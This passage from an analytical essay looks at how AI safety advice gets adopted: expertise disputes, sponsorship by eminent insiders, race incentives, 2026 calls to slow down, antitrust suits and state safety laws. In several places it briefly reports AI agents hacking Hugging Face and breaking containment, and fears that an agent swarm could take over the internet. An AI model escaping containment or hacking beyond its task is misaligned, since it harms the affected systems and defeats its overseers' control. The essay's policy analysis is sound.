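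Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, people without training can see that the person knows something. This method works poorly for predictions about extinction, since nobody would be left to check if it happened. Laypeople can instead check smaller predictions, such as how capable language models would become. LeCun's record on this is poor for someone so eminent, and he now makes large exceptions for mathematics and software. He could still be right that such systems are easy to contain.

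### How the safety community presented itself

Researchers also had reasons to be wary of the people giving the advice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk set up their own funders, training programmes and forums outside universities. Krueger told the magazine that until quite recently most academics had written them off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the wariness to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

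Many of these researchers avoided academic conferences because they were slow. Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest take about three months, which is like three years elsewhere. Some published on LessWrong, an online forum where academics could also find posts about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics". Krueger warned its users that established researchers might think they were too ignorant to recognise their own ignorance. In 2023 he listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia had given him for not publishing in the usual places: they were busy, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. But to change a whole field's habits, they would need to reach people they didn't already work with.

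The separation probably made the research worse as well as less persuasive. Academics complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, kept reinventing existing methods. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement inside such a small circle should also count for less. Its members share offices, houses and funders, many of them connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the greatest dangers. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which makes the magazine's criticism more credible. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push".

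Academics are partly to blame for the split. For years they treated AI safety as fringe, so people who cared about it had few places in universities to work on it. Once those people had gone elsewhere, academics could dismiss them for lacking peer-reviewed work. This seems to be changing, since Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

Another criticism, made by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) in *AI Safety for Everyone*, is that presenting AI safety as a matter of human extinction risks creating resistance to safety measures in general. Someone who hears that safety is about extinction, and thinks extinction is nonsense, may reject even a sensible test. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to show how much ordinary safety research exists. Of the eight types of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers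 in data, which has little to do with AI takeover. This is partly because they searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a great many papers on noisy data use the word "robust".

The review shows that people who doubted the extinction warnings still had plenty of safety work to support, but it doesn't test whether talk of extinction puts people off that work. The sceptics of 2026 are weak evidence that it doesn't have to, because they reject the warnings and still want ordinary precautions. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, complains in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, though, that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made AI's real harms worse. But all these people have thought about AI for decades. A manager deciding whether to pay for another month of testing might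 not separate extinction warnings from ordinary precautions as carefully.

### Who is trespassing

Yampolskiy's main reply is that AI researchers are the "wrong experts". Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert in its hazards, just as a programmer isn't necessarily a security expert. He says someone can know everything about cement and still not know where to put the emergency exits. If he is right, AI researchers who confidently dismiss the danger are judging matters outside their expertise too.

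LeCun's own explanation of the Hugging Face incident supports this. He told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, some of the world's most skilled AI builders misjudged a hazard in their own test environment.

The risk of extinction is also a highly hybridized question. It depends on how models learn, computer security, how companies behave in a race, and what governments do when something goes wrong. AI researchers know far more than outsiders about how models learn but have no special training in the other subjects, and Field's survey suggests that many barely know the arguments. Ballantyne would tell both sides to be less confident. This would affect the two sides differently, because someone who is unsure whether a technology could kill everyone has good reason to take modest precautions, though not every demanding one.

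But showing that AI researchers are trespassing does not show that their critics are experts. A cement expert may have nothing useful to say about exits but should have a say in whether the building will fall down, and many of AI's hazards depend on how the systems work. Yampolskiy is also inconsistent about credentials. He would discount psychologists and web developers who comment on AI safety without training in it. Yet he defends safety researchers who don't write code because, he argues, nobody needs to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of biological weapons. Both positions could be right, but he would have to say which training matters. He also appeals to a scientific consensus in the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are already worried.

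Anyone, even a former insider, can make claims outside their expertise. Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, and said on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus thinks Coxon is well placed to report what people at those companies believe, but that some of his other claims are outside his expertise.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, suggests what the relevant skills might be. Mainstream AI researchers try to show what a system can do, and usually report its average performance. Safety researchers have to show what a system will not do, even in rare cases or when someone is trying to make it misbehave. If a model succeeds 99.9% of the time, its average is excellent, but a safety researcher has to focus on the other 0.1%. Commercial aviation holds itself to this kind of standard, aiming for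 less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A person could have a very successful career in AI without ever having to think about failure this way.

The safety specialists may not have mastered these skills either. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. This was a tiny pilot with one reader, so the true proportions could be very different, but independent checks are unlikely to be common. Navaie also concedes that no finite set of tests could show that a general-purpose system is completely safe, citing Narayanan and Kapoor.

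A fair contest would help to settle whose skills are relevant. Before testing a new model, a company could ask its own engineers, outside security specialists, safety researchers and a few philosophers to write down what they expect to go wrong, with probabilities, and score the predictions afterwards. It could also give each group the same system for a week and count the serious flaws they find. If the engineers won easily and often, Yampolskiy's reply would be much weaker. If they lost to the security specialists, companies would know to consult those specialists about sandboxes. Companies would learn less about extinction, because predicting a sandbox failure is very different from predicting the end of humanity, and skills often fail to carry over even from a street market to a classroom.

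## The view that a respected insider gets outside advice adopted

A researcher with no time to check outside advice can wait until a trusted colleague has checked it. On this view, most outside safety advice enters a field this way. A philosopher or safety engineer may make an argument for years, but researchers in the field take it up only when one of their own leading figures does. In the strict version of this view, advice always needs such a sponsor. A weaker version, which is easier to believe, is that a sponsor makes adoption faster or more likely.

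The history of AI safety seems to fit this view, although machine learning also improved enormously between 2003 and 2016, which made the worry more plausible whoever voiced it. Transformer traces work on alignment to the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago, and credits a handful of established academics with bringing the subject to mainstream machine learning researchers. In 2003 Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, popularised the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wrecks the world because its only goal is to make paperclips. In 2016 Russell, a computer scientist, founded a research centre on AI safety at Berkeley. The idea gained respectability as it passed from Yudkowsky to Bostrom and then to Russell.

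Baum recommends messengers whom AI developers respect, because developers are more likely to listen to them. Baum's examples come mostly from other fields, so this is a reasonable guess about AI researchers, not a finding. It also leaves open why they would listen. There are several possible reasons, and which sponsors would help may depend on which one applies.

### Advice from someone similar

The sociologist Everett Rogers opens *Diffusion of Innovations*, his textbook on how new ideas spread, with a failed campaign to persuade housewives in a Peruvian village of two hundred families to boil their drinking water. A health worker called Nelida spent two years on the campaign. She visited 21 of the families between 15 and 25 times each, and a doctor gave public talks in support, but only eleven families took up the habit. Rogers thinks Nelida worked with the wrong women and ignored the ones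 whom other villagers copied. One of the women she worked with was known as "the sickly one", and another came from the highlands and never really fitted in, so few villagers wanted to copy either of them.

Rogers calls such people opinion leaders. They often influence what those around them think and do, without needing a formal position. They earn this influence by being competent, approachable and respectful of the group's norms. People mostly talk to others like themselves, a tendency Rogers calls homophily, and understand them more easily. But someone exactly like the listener has nothing new to tell them, so the ideal messenger resembles the listener in everything except knowledge of the new idea. An AI researcher who has read the philosophers comes close to this ideal.

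Nelida's failure is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because Rogers also blames the villagers' belief that only sick people should drink boiled water. The village's opinion leaders presumably shared that belief and might have refused to help. Health workers in other Peruvian villages persuaded 15 to 20% of housewives, which is better but still a small share. The doctor's talks are a closer parallel to AI. The doctor was highly respected but was not one of the housewives, and the talks achieved little. Stephen Hawking was a similarly respected outsider when he warned AI researchers about AI.

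Rogers also describes Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross's 1941 interviews with 259 Iowa farmers about a new hybrid corn. The typical farmer first heard of it from a salesman, but neighbours were the most common source of persuasion. More generally, a summary of Rogers's work, *Diffusion of Innovations, by Everett Rogers (1995)*, says that the mass media spread news quickly and can change weakly held attitudes, while close personal ties usually do more to change strong ones. Bostrom's bestseller could therefore make AI researchers notice his argument, but a colleague had a better chance of changing a firm opinion.

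Even so, the farmers took about nine years on average to adopt hybrid corn after hearing about it, although it yielded about 20% more. They could see the results in a neighbour's field, whereas AI researchers cannot see a disaster that a colleague's precautions prevented and have to rely more on the colleague's word. A sponsor may therefore matter more for safety advice than for seed, but it is also harder to tell whether the sponsor was right.

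### Famous names get read

Sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on interviews in which Nobel laureates said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named the pattern after the verse in St Matthew's Gospel in which those who have plenty receive more. He thought it unfair to individuals but possibly useful to science, because it helps people decide what to read. One study found that chemists read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. In another, psychologists based 15 to 23% of their choices of what to read on who the authors were.

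Merton also expected people to read a leading scientist's paper more carefully, and so get more out of it, because they assume it is probably important. Careful reading could make a considerable difference to a long philosophical argument that a hasty reader might mistake for science fiction.

One laureate told the interviewer that a student's paper might go unread without the laureate's name on it, but that with the name, the student would get too little of the credit. An outsider whose advice a famous researcher takes up faces a similar dilemma, because people may come to think the idea was the researcher's own. The advice works just as well whoever gets the credit, but if researchers forget that it came from an outsider, its success gives them no reason to listen to the next one.

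Bostrom already had attention, since his book had annoyed most of the field. Help getting attention is worth more to someone obscure, such as a safety engineer whose report nobody has opened. Rogers suggests that obscurity was one of James Lind's problems. In 1747 Lind, a naval physician, gave oranges and lemons to sailors with scurvy, who recovered within days, but the British Navy did not adopt citrus fruit until 1795. Lind was not prominent in naval medicine, and other people were promoting rival remedies. Reports from Captain Cook, who was far better known, did not support citrus, so a well-known person can also delay the adoption of good advice.

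### What an endorsement is worth

A respected researcher's endorsement is informative because colleagues will trust the researcher less if the advice turns out to be silly. This gives the researcher a reason to check the advice before vouching for it. How much the endorsement should change a listener's mind depends on how well the sponsor can tell good advice from bad.

As a made-up example, suppose a researcher thinks 5% of outside recommendations deserve action, and a careful sponsor endorses 40% of the good ones and 4% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are good and 950 are bad, so the sponsor endorses 20 good ones and 38 bad ones. Of those 58, 20 deserve action, or about 34%. The endorsement multiplies the researcher's starting odds of 1 to 19 by 10 (0.40 ÷ 0.04).

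| Who has endorsed the recommendation | Odds that it deserves action | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One careful sponsor | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| Two careful sponsors who judged it independently | 100 to 19 | 84% |
| One careful sponsor and a second who largely follows the first (multiplying the odds by 2) | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| One careless sponsor, who endorses 40% of good advice and 30% of bad | 1.3 to 19 | 7% |

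In this example, advice with one careful sponsor is still more likely to be bad than good. The sponsor's support is a good reason to spend an afternoon reading the advice, but perhaps not to redesign a system. As with Goldman's experts, a second opinion counts for much more when it is independent of the first. The careless sponsor's support gives the researcher almost no evidence that the advice is good, though that sponsor may be just as eminent.

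The researcher also learns little from the absence of a sponsor. The careful sponsor passes over 942 recommendations, 30 of them good, so the lack of an endorsement lowers the chance that a recommendation deserves action only from 5% to about 3%. A field that acted only on endorsed advice would miss 30 of the 50 good recommendations. If fields need a sponsor before they will act on outside advice, they are missing much of the good advice they get.

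How much weight a sponsor's endorsement deserves depends on how rarely the sponsor endorses bad advice. Fear of losing face makes bad endorsements rare when colleagues will eventually find out who was right, but with existential risk they may not find out for decades, if ever. A senior AI researcher who warned of extinction in 2014 risked looking foolish immediately, whether or not the warning was correct. Taking that risk is good evidence that the researcher was sincere, but weaker evidence that the warning was correct. To judge that, it would help to know which other warnings the researcher had looked into and rejected.

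### Cover for junior researchers

Some researchers may already agree with the advice but be afraid to admit it. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote that researchers shied away from work on advanced future AI for fear of "losing our respectability". Hobbhahn met doctoral students with a similar worry. An eminent professor has less to fear and can raise the subject first. A student who raises it afterwards is agreeing with the professor rather than with strangers on an internet forum.

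People who wanted the field to take the risk seriously saw early on that support from respected insiders was useful. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, recommended an article by Scott Alexander, who then blogged at Slate Star Codex. Alexander listed only the most prestigious researchers, such as full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers. A student could show such a list to a doubtful supervisor, though it could not establish how common the worry was.

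A respected insider's support should have the most effect where many people already privately agree with the advice. If half a laboratory is worried and each person feels alone, one senior colleague speaking up could change the discussion within a week. If nobody is worried, junior researchers may express agreement only to please that colleague. An observer could tell the two laboratories apart only by what people did after the senior colleague lost interest.

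Baum argues that making it normal for researchers to care about how their work affects society is often more effective than persuading them one at a time. Such a norm can also outlast the person who started it. Russell had called for this change in the field's norms, wanting concern about consequences to become part of "how practitioners define what they do".

Senior researchers can do more than endorse outside advice, because they control jobs, money and thesis topics. Russell's centre at Berkeley gave people somewhere to do safety work without leaving academic computer science. A student might have joined because of his reputation, his arguments or the funding. Some of the apparent influence of a respected name may therefore come from ordinary incentives.

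### Putting advice in the field's own terms

A sponsor can also restate a philosopher's warning as a problem that engineers recognise. Bostrom had worried about a very capable machine with the wrong goals. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, treats this as a design flaw in what he calls AI's standard model, in which people give a system a fixed objective and the system optimises it. He argues that this model will become untenable as AI spreads into the real world, because people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly. For example, a system told to maximise the time people spend on a website might keep them angry. Russell proposes a research programme to fix the flaw by building machines that remain uncertain about the true objective.

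Russell also made the moral point in engineering terms. *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reports that he compared AI developers who disclaim responsibility for how people use their products to a civil engineer who designs a bridge and leaves others to worry about whether it stays up. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, agreed, saying that people who make enormously powerful tools cannot be neutral about how those tools are used. An engineer could dismiss Greene's version as a lecture on ethics from a psychologist, but Russell's is harder to dismiss because it implies that the engineer is bad at engineering.

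Baum's main example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It sets out technical problems in preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm, and presents them as relevant to near-term systems. Amodei said in an interview that the same problems mattered for long-term AI and that people on both sides of the argument had praised the paper. They could all work on the problems without first agreeing about superintelligence.

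But translating advice takes knowledge of both fields, not fame. A doctoral student who understood Bostrom and machine learning equally well could do it. If sponsors help mainly by translating, outsiders should spend less time courting prize-winners and more finding competent co-authors. Russell was famous and also translated the advice, so we can't tell from his example which mattered more. A proper test would change only the author's name on the same text, as researchers later did with a paper by a Nobel laureate.

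### Trusting names instead of arguments

One objection is that scientists are supposed to judge a claim by its evidence. Merton retells a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, who submitted a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. His name was missing from the manuscript, and a committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the committee members learned who had written it, they found that it had merit after all. Merton warned that respect for reputation can become an "idol of authority" that holds back knowledge, though he admitted almost nobody knew how often this happened.

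The committee was probably right in the end, since Rayleigh was a superb physicist. But the same method could have got a bad paper by Rayleigh accepted, and would not have helped a good paper by someone unknown. Merton gives the example of John Waterston's classic paper on the speed of molecules, which the Royal Society rejected as "nothing but nonsense".

Defenders of sponsorship can reply that people should use a sponsor's name only to choose what to read, and then judge the argument for themselves. This is sensible for those with the time and skill to check. Everyone else will go on trusting the name, and whether that matters depends on the advice. The highland woman in Rogers's story boiled water because she wanted Nelida's approval, and boiling killed the germs whether or not she understood why. But a researcher who looks for dangerous flaws in a model only to please a senior colleague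 may stop at the first respectable-looking result. That could be worse than not looking at all if others then assume the model is safe.

### Sponsors who soften the advice

Making advice more acceptable can also make it weaker. Baum suggests emphasising near-term problems such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, because AI researchers more readily accept that these matter. Baum hopes this will also help with long-term dangers. Researchers who get used to caring about the effects of their work should still care when today's distant possibilities arrive, just as norms against slavery and racism have lasted. Some may also start thinking about the ethics of future generations and come to worry about the long term.

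Both could happen, but researchers might equally make a product fairer and feel they had done their share. AI companies have spent more on safety as long-term possibilities have turned into current products, as Baum would have hoped. But accidents and new laws were pushing them the same way, so it is hard to know how much the norms contributed.

Advice to build a system differently is easier for a sponsor to pass on than advice not to build it, because it easily becomes a research problem, with papers to write and systems to improve, while advice not to build gives engineers nothing to work on. A sponsor can therefore pick out the part of an outsider's advice that the field already finds attractive, without meaning to mislead anyone. Outsiders who want to know how much a sponsor has helped can check whether the unwelcome part also reached the field.

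### How long a sponsor stays respected

A sponsor may also be respected in only part of a field, as Russell found when deep-learning researchers discounted him. Outsiders could recruit a sponsor in each part, but sponsors recruited by the same campaign are less likely to have judged the advice independently.

A sponsor can lose influence by campaigning. Rogers warns that outsiders can wear out opinion leaders by relying on them too much, and that followers may come to see a leader as one of the campaigners. According to Rogers, opinion leaders also tend to share their group's norms, so in a group that dislikes change, they usually dislike it too. The insiders with the most influence may therefore be the least willing to back an unpopular recommendation, and may lose some of that influence if they do.

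Merton is more encouraging. He suggests that scientists who reach a certain level of eminence rarely fall far below it. Both views could be right, because a Nobel prize winner keeps the honour but can lose influence if colleagues decide that the winner's best work is in the past.

Public campaigns also attract public insults. Robert Atkinson, the president of a technology think tank, accused those who promoted beneficial AI of "Luddite-induced paranoia", singling out Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute's *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* answered that thousands of AI researchers, including many of the field's leading experts, had endorsed the agenda in two open letters. If even Gates and Musk can be called Luddites, any sponsor can be. But Atkinson was not an AI researcher, so his accusation is weak evidence about whether sponsors lost the respect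 of their own colleagues.

### When equally eminent people disagree

A field usually has more than one respected figure. Russell argued that AI posed an existential risk, while Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". In the made-up example, one careful sponsor raised the chance that a recommendation deserved action from 5% to 34%. Suppose an equally careful sceptic publicly rejects 40% of bad recommendations and 4% of good ones. If the sceptic judged this recommendation independently and rejected it, the chance would fall back to 5%.

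The sceptic's objection cancels the endorsement's value as evidence, but researchers have still noticed the advice and can still work on any engineering problems the sponsor drew from it. A student who agrees with the advice also looks much less odd when an eminent professor does too, even if another objects. A public quarrel between two such professors can therefore make a once-fringe question respectable without settling it. It is much less likely to get the whole field to accept a burdensome precaution, because anyone who would rather not take it can side with the sceptic.

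## The view that rules, incentives and accidents do the work

Even if every eminent AI researcher backed a precaution, a company that took it could still lose customers and investors to one that didn't. So some people think persuading experts matters much less than changing what their employers stand to gain or lose. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large companies, and that researchers writing about alignment have much less. On this view, a field changes when the law requires it to, or when an accident makes carelessness look expensive.

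### A race between two believers

In a hypothetical example, two AI companies, A and B, compete in a market worth 100. Each can race or take longer over safety. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 10% if neither races, and it rises by ten percentage points for each company that does. The leaders of both companies accept these numbers, so neither needs a philosopher or a prize-winner to convince them of the danger.

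| What A can expect | If B paces | If B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 45 (90% of 50) | 16 (80% of 20) |
| A races | 64 (80% of 80) | 35 (70% of 50) |

A gains 19 by racing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and each expects 35, though each could expect 45 if both paced. They also triple the chance of catastrophe. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 20 for racing would solve it, because each company would then do better by pacing, whether or not it trusted the other.

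The example treats a catastrophe as no worse than bankruptcy, but a leader who cares about other people's lives would count it as far worse. With these numbers, A's leader should pace even if B races, provided the leader counts a catastrophe as an extra loss of more than 190, about twice the value of the whole market. Anyone who expects the catastrophe to be human extinction presumably would. So the race argument also depends on the assumption that slowing down unilaterally would barely reduce the danger, which is more plausible when there are many competitors, or when the one that would take the lead is more reckless. If slowing down cut the risk by only one percentage point, the extra loss would have to exceed 2,000 to justify pacing.

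Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, doubts that companies face this dilemma. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports his view that every company already has an incentive to train its models safely and faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also thinks market forces are enough. They have a point about ordinary accidents, where the company responsible bears much of the cost. But a large enough catastrophe would ruin careful companies too, and there might be no court left to award damages.

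### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Based on the example, people who accepted the warning but did not want to act on it alone would ask for much the same thing.

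Their bosses soon joined them. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to increase model capabilities more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed it within an hour and Sam Altman of OpenAI shortly after noon. That evening Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who chairs Google DeepMind, said its general direction was right, though the details needed work.

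In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The advice to slow down was years old, but an accident helped persuade one of the people best placed to follow it.

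Critics doubted that AI companies were willing to slow down. Two days before the essay appeared, the journalist Shultz (2026) published *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*. TechRadar wrote in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that nobody seemed willing to slow the race. In September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful.

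It is hard to check whether the companies slowed down, partly because of how they defined slowing down. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and nobody outside OpenAI can see how fast it would otherwise have gone. The companies did change some of their conduct. OpenAI put off its share offering, and stopped training its most capable models for about eleven days after another containment failure. Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November.

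These steps count against the strictest version of the race argument, that no company will ever take on a burden alone. But letting in evaluators hurts a company far less than falling behind its rivals for a year. The limits on the rate of progress that Amodei wanted companies to agree on were still only a proposal in November. So the companies followed the less burdensome advice on their own but did not follow the more burdensome advice without a rule, as we would expect if the race argument were right.

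Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei benefits from this account, but if it is right, persuading researchers matters even in a race, because they can put careless companies at a disadvantage by refusing to work for them. Bengio asked researchers to do this in his October letter.

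### The companies' answer

The companies told their critics that they had asked for rules. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for several serious risks and legal power for the government to block dangerous systems. Days before the September essay, OpenAI had also called for mandatory national safety requirements.

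A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule against racing that also binds its competitors, even if it would not follow that rule alone. So asking for regulation while continuing to race isn't hypocritical in itself. But a company that wanted to shut out smaller competitors might ask for the same thing. The former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. A refusal would not reveal much about their motives, since a sincere company could also refuse to slow down alone.

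How companies treat actual bills is a better test, and the industry's record is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes it as a narrow measure that large parts of the tech industry still fought with all their might. The governor vetoed the bill. In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal legislation that would go much further, with independent audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Anthropic later opposes a bill containing these measures, its critics will have a stronger case.

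President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and on 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the two-company example, a promise like this changes none of the numbers in the table unless breaking it would damage a company's reputation.

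Foreign competition also limits how much American companies can slow down. Amodei writes that if they slow down by more than their lead over China allows, Chinese projects would overtake them. A national law could end the race between Anthropic and OpenAI without ending the race between countries.

### An agreement to slow down may be illegal

The two companies in the example could also escape the dilemma by agreeing to pace themselves. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and such agreements may hurt customers. Amodei therefore asked the American government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work.

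On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, largely through their public statements on 12 September, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They cite the July statement as an earlier sign of coordination.

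The plaintiffs object to private agreements between companies. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements were allowed to control its safety. The plaintiffs' position would rule out one of the few ways to escape the race that needs no new law. It would still let a company slow down alone, but according to the race argument, companies won't do that.

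Praising a rival's essay in public is not obviously an agreement, and if the critics are right that nobody has slowed down, subscribers have not lost much yet. But even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers nervous about the next meeting. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter companies from working together on safety even when the benefits were clear. Lawfare has published a proposal for regulators to say that they would weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. That would help companies share test results, but it would help less with an agreement to slow down and would not stop subscribers from suing.

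### What three states require

With no federal law, states have imposed some safety practices. The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act* describes the main duties under the New York and California laws. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

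| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

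The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must meet its publishing and reporting requirements even if no one has persuaded their engineers, so laws like this take a recommendation straight to the last stage of adoption. Complying also puts a company at little disadvantage, because its large competitors must comply too.

But none of these duties requires anyone to slow down. The fines are also small compared with the rewards of racing. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. In the example, a company gained 19% of the market by racing. The states have not ended the race. They have mostly required companies to tell the public what they are doing, which may make carelessness more embarrassing.

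The laws are slow, too. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, but the first Illinois audits don't start until 2028. If he was right about the timing, any protection before the audits start will have to come from what companies and their staff do voluntarily.

### Why rules may still need sponsors

People who think sponsors are decisive can reply that somebody has to convince the lawmakers, few of whom can judge for themselves whether an AI system is dangerous. Musk said similarly that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to decide which models should be released. In October 2026, after several well-publicised incidents, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400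 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The scientists could cite the incidents as evidence and explain why even those that had done little damage were alarming.

The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that expert credibility is one of the AI safety community's strongest assets, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin it. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Congress will act on AI in any case, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the law. Both can be right, because voters may get a law passed without help from professors, but voters worried about jobs or data centres are unlikely to ask for safety cases, so someone with technical knowledge has to put a requirement for them in the bill.

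But a credible witness doesn't have to be eminent. Jacob Coxon was not a famous scientist when he left Anthropic, yet his warning came only days before the leaders' calls to slow down. The midterms were also approaching, and Berkowitz reports that, with 51 days left, legislators suddenly saw that they could gain politically by cracking down on AI. He suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

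Sponsors may matter more once a law is in force. Engineers who think a rule is pointless can comply on paper only, and whistleblower protections achieve nothing if no employee thinks there is anything to report. A respected colleague who takes the rules seriously could change their minds. Audits and embedded evaluators make compliance less dependent on employees' goodwill, though auditors also rely on staff to show them where to look. California's law is less than a year old and the other two have not taken effect, so it is too early to say how much companies will do beyond completing the required paperwork.

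### Telling the views apart

The events of September 2026 cannot settle which view is right, because the Hugging Face incident, the leaders' endorsements and the threat of new laws all came within about three months. Two other kinds of case would be more informative, because each would disprove the strict version of one view.

- *A field adopts a practice after a sponsor backs it, but before any relevant rule or accident.* There should also be no serious threat of a rule, since companies may adopt a practice to head one off. And the practice should cost something, because people can take up cheap advice without being under any pressure.
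- *A field adopts a practice after a rule requires it, although no respected insider has backed it.* Such a case would count for more if people did the work properly when no inspector was likely to check.

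## Does the name behind a recommendation change expert judgement?

If a sponsor's name matters in itself, experts should rate the same advice more highly when a respected colleague has signed it. Economists have tested this on reviewers for a finance journal and found a very large effect. Researchers have also asked AI experts for their views on safety texts by various people, but those texts differed in much more than the author's name.

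### One paper under two names

Vernon Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations by the end of 2021. Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher at the same university, had 42. They wrote a finance paper together. *Nobel and novice* (2022), by Huber, Inoua, Smith and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a journal's editor sent that paper to about 3,300 potential reviewers. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and the rest saw no name. Some journals do show reviewers just one author. The paper wasn't online, so reviewers couldn't look up who else had written it.

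The cleanest comparison is among 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper before they saw any name and then received one of three versions.

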